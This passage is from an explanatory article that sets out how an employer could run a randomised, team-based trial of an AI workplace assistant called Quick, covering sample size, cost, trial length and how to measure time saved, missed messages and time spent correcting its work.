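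Most people in the experiment had few colleagues with Copilot, and the authors suggest this may be why meetings did not change. A worker can reorganise an inbox alone but needs everyone's agreement to shorten a weekly meeting. A company that gives Quick to whole teams might see changes that the experiment could not detect. The evidence for this is weak so far, because workers with more colleagues who had Copilot did not benefit significantly more than the others.

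### A trial that an employer could run

An employer could find out whether Quick saves work by giving it to some randomly chosen teams and comparing them with the rest. Choosing whole teams is better than choosing individuals because colleagues share Quick's spaces and agents. If only one employee on a team had Quick, she might forward its briefings to a teammate in the comparison group, who would then benefit from it too.

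But a trial by team needs more people, because members of a team tend to have similar workloads, so ten people on one team provide less information than ten people from different teams. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the team size and r measures how alike teammates are. With 60 teams of ten and r = 0.1, the 600 people count as 600 ÷ 1.9, or about 316.

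A trial with 60 teams would be just large enough to detect an effect the size of Copilot's. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 1.3 hours a week, assuming that email time varies between people as much as it did in the Copilot experiment and that each person's earlier email time predicts their later email time well (a correlation of 0.8). With ten teams, the saving would have to be more than three hours a week to have the same chance of being detected. AWS's free 25-person trial is useful for estimating costs but far too small to detect an effect like Copilot's.

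Quick Professional for the 300 people in the chosen teams would cost $6,250 a month, or $37,500 for six months, not counting any extra agent hours. The other teams should keep the tools they already have, including Copilot if the company pays for it, so that the trial measures what Quick adds beyond those tools. The company should also promise the other teams Quick at the end of the trial if it works, since they may otherwise sign up for free accounts on their own.

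Six months is a sensible length for the trial. In the Copilot experiment, 55% of people with a licence used it at the start, but only about 37% did in a typical week of the last two months. Companies may also need time to organise their data and change their routines before they see a return, according to a Morgan Stanley survey that Millward cites. The employer should also collect a month or two of records before the trial to compare each team with its own past.

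To measure time, the employer should add up the time people spend in email, chat and Quick itself, including approving requests and setting up agents. Counting reading time separately from email sessions would avoid the confusion between 12 minutes and 77.

Missed messages need to be counted by hand. Reviewers who don't know which teams have Quick could take a random sample of messages from the original mailboxes and chat programs, with the employees' agreement, decide which ones needed a reply and by when, and then look for the replies. They have to do this for both groups, because people miss messages without Quick too. Reliably telling a 4% miss rate from a 6% one requires about 1,900 messages that needed a reply in each group, and somewhat more if some teams are much more careful than others.

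The employer also has to measure the time people spend correcting Quick's work. On a few randomly chosen days, employees could note how long they spent checking each draft or report, what they changed, and whether they had to undo something an agent had done. Suppose a customer briefing used to take the representative 40 minutes, and she now spends 10 minutes checking Quick's version and 5 correcting it, which saves her 25 minutes. If one briefing in ten contains a mistake that she finds only after the meeting, and each mistake takes two hours to fix, she spends an average of 12 more minutes per briefing and saves only 13.

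To see whether the feed or the agents made the difference, the employer could have teams use only the feed for the first three months, then allow scheduled agents. If missed messages rise in the feed-only period, the feed is the likely cause. If correction time jumps after agents are allowed, managers should review the agents' overnight work.
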